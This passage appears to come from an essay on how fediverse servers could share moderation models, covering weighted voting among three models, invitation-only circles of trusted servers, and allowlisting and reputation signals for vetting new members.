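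Bin Zia and colleagues suggest adjusting the voting weights, but this does little when only three models vote. If the large server's model has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 1 each, any two models that agree still outvote the third, as they would with equal weights. Weighting votes by trust has the same limitation unless one model's weight exceeds the other two combined, in which case that model decides every vote. To limit large servers' influence, a server has to act when it selects partners, for example by reserving one of the three places for a small server that has passed the trust floor and is a reasonable match.

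A small invited circle avoids most of these problems. In a group of ten servers, each can download the other nine models, about 29 MB at ModPair's average size, and test them all on its own posts, so no server needs to rely on a stranger's ratings. Fake servers can't join without an invitation, and when a model performs badly, its receiver can ask the sender whether the cause is a mistake or a different rule. ModPair lost only 1.1% of its average score when servers chose from a shortlist of five, so a small pool need not reduce accuracy much. But those five were servers whose users already followed one another, and a circle of administrators who are friends but run very different communities would do worse.

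Invitations also fit where moderators seem to be heading. IFTAS expects that allowlisting, in which a server deals only with servers it has approved, and greylisting, in which it restricts unfamiliar ones, may soon replace federation that is open by default. It is also developing reputation signals to help administrators assess new domains. A circle could use these signals when considering an applicant, then run the applicant's model for a few months without giving it a vote.

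An invited circle leaves out servers whose administrators don't know the right people, including many of the new servers with no labelled posts. A member can also turn malicious or lose control of its server, so members should still limit each model to one vote in three and accept only files that can't run code. Circles could grow by sharing members, with a server in two circles recommending models from one to the other. Trust scores would become worthwhile once there were too many servers for administrators to test every model and talk to every sender. By then, the circle could use its history of real exchanges to choose its pre-trusted members.
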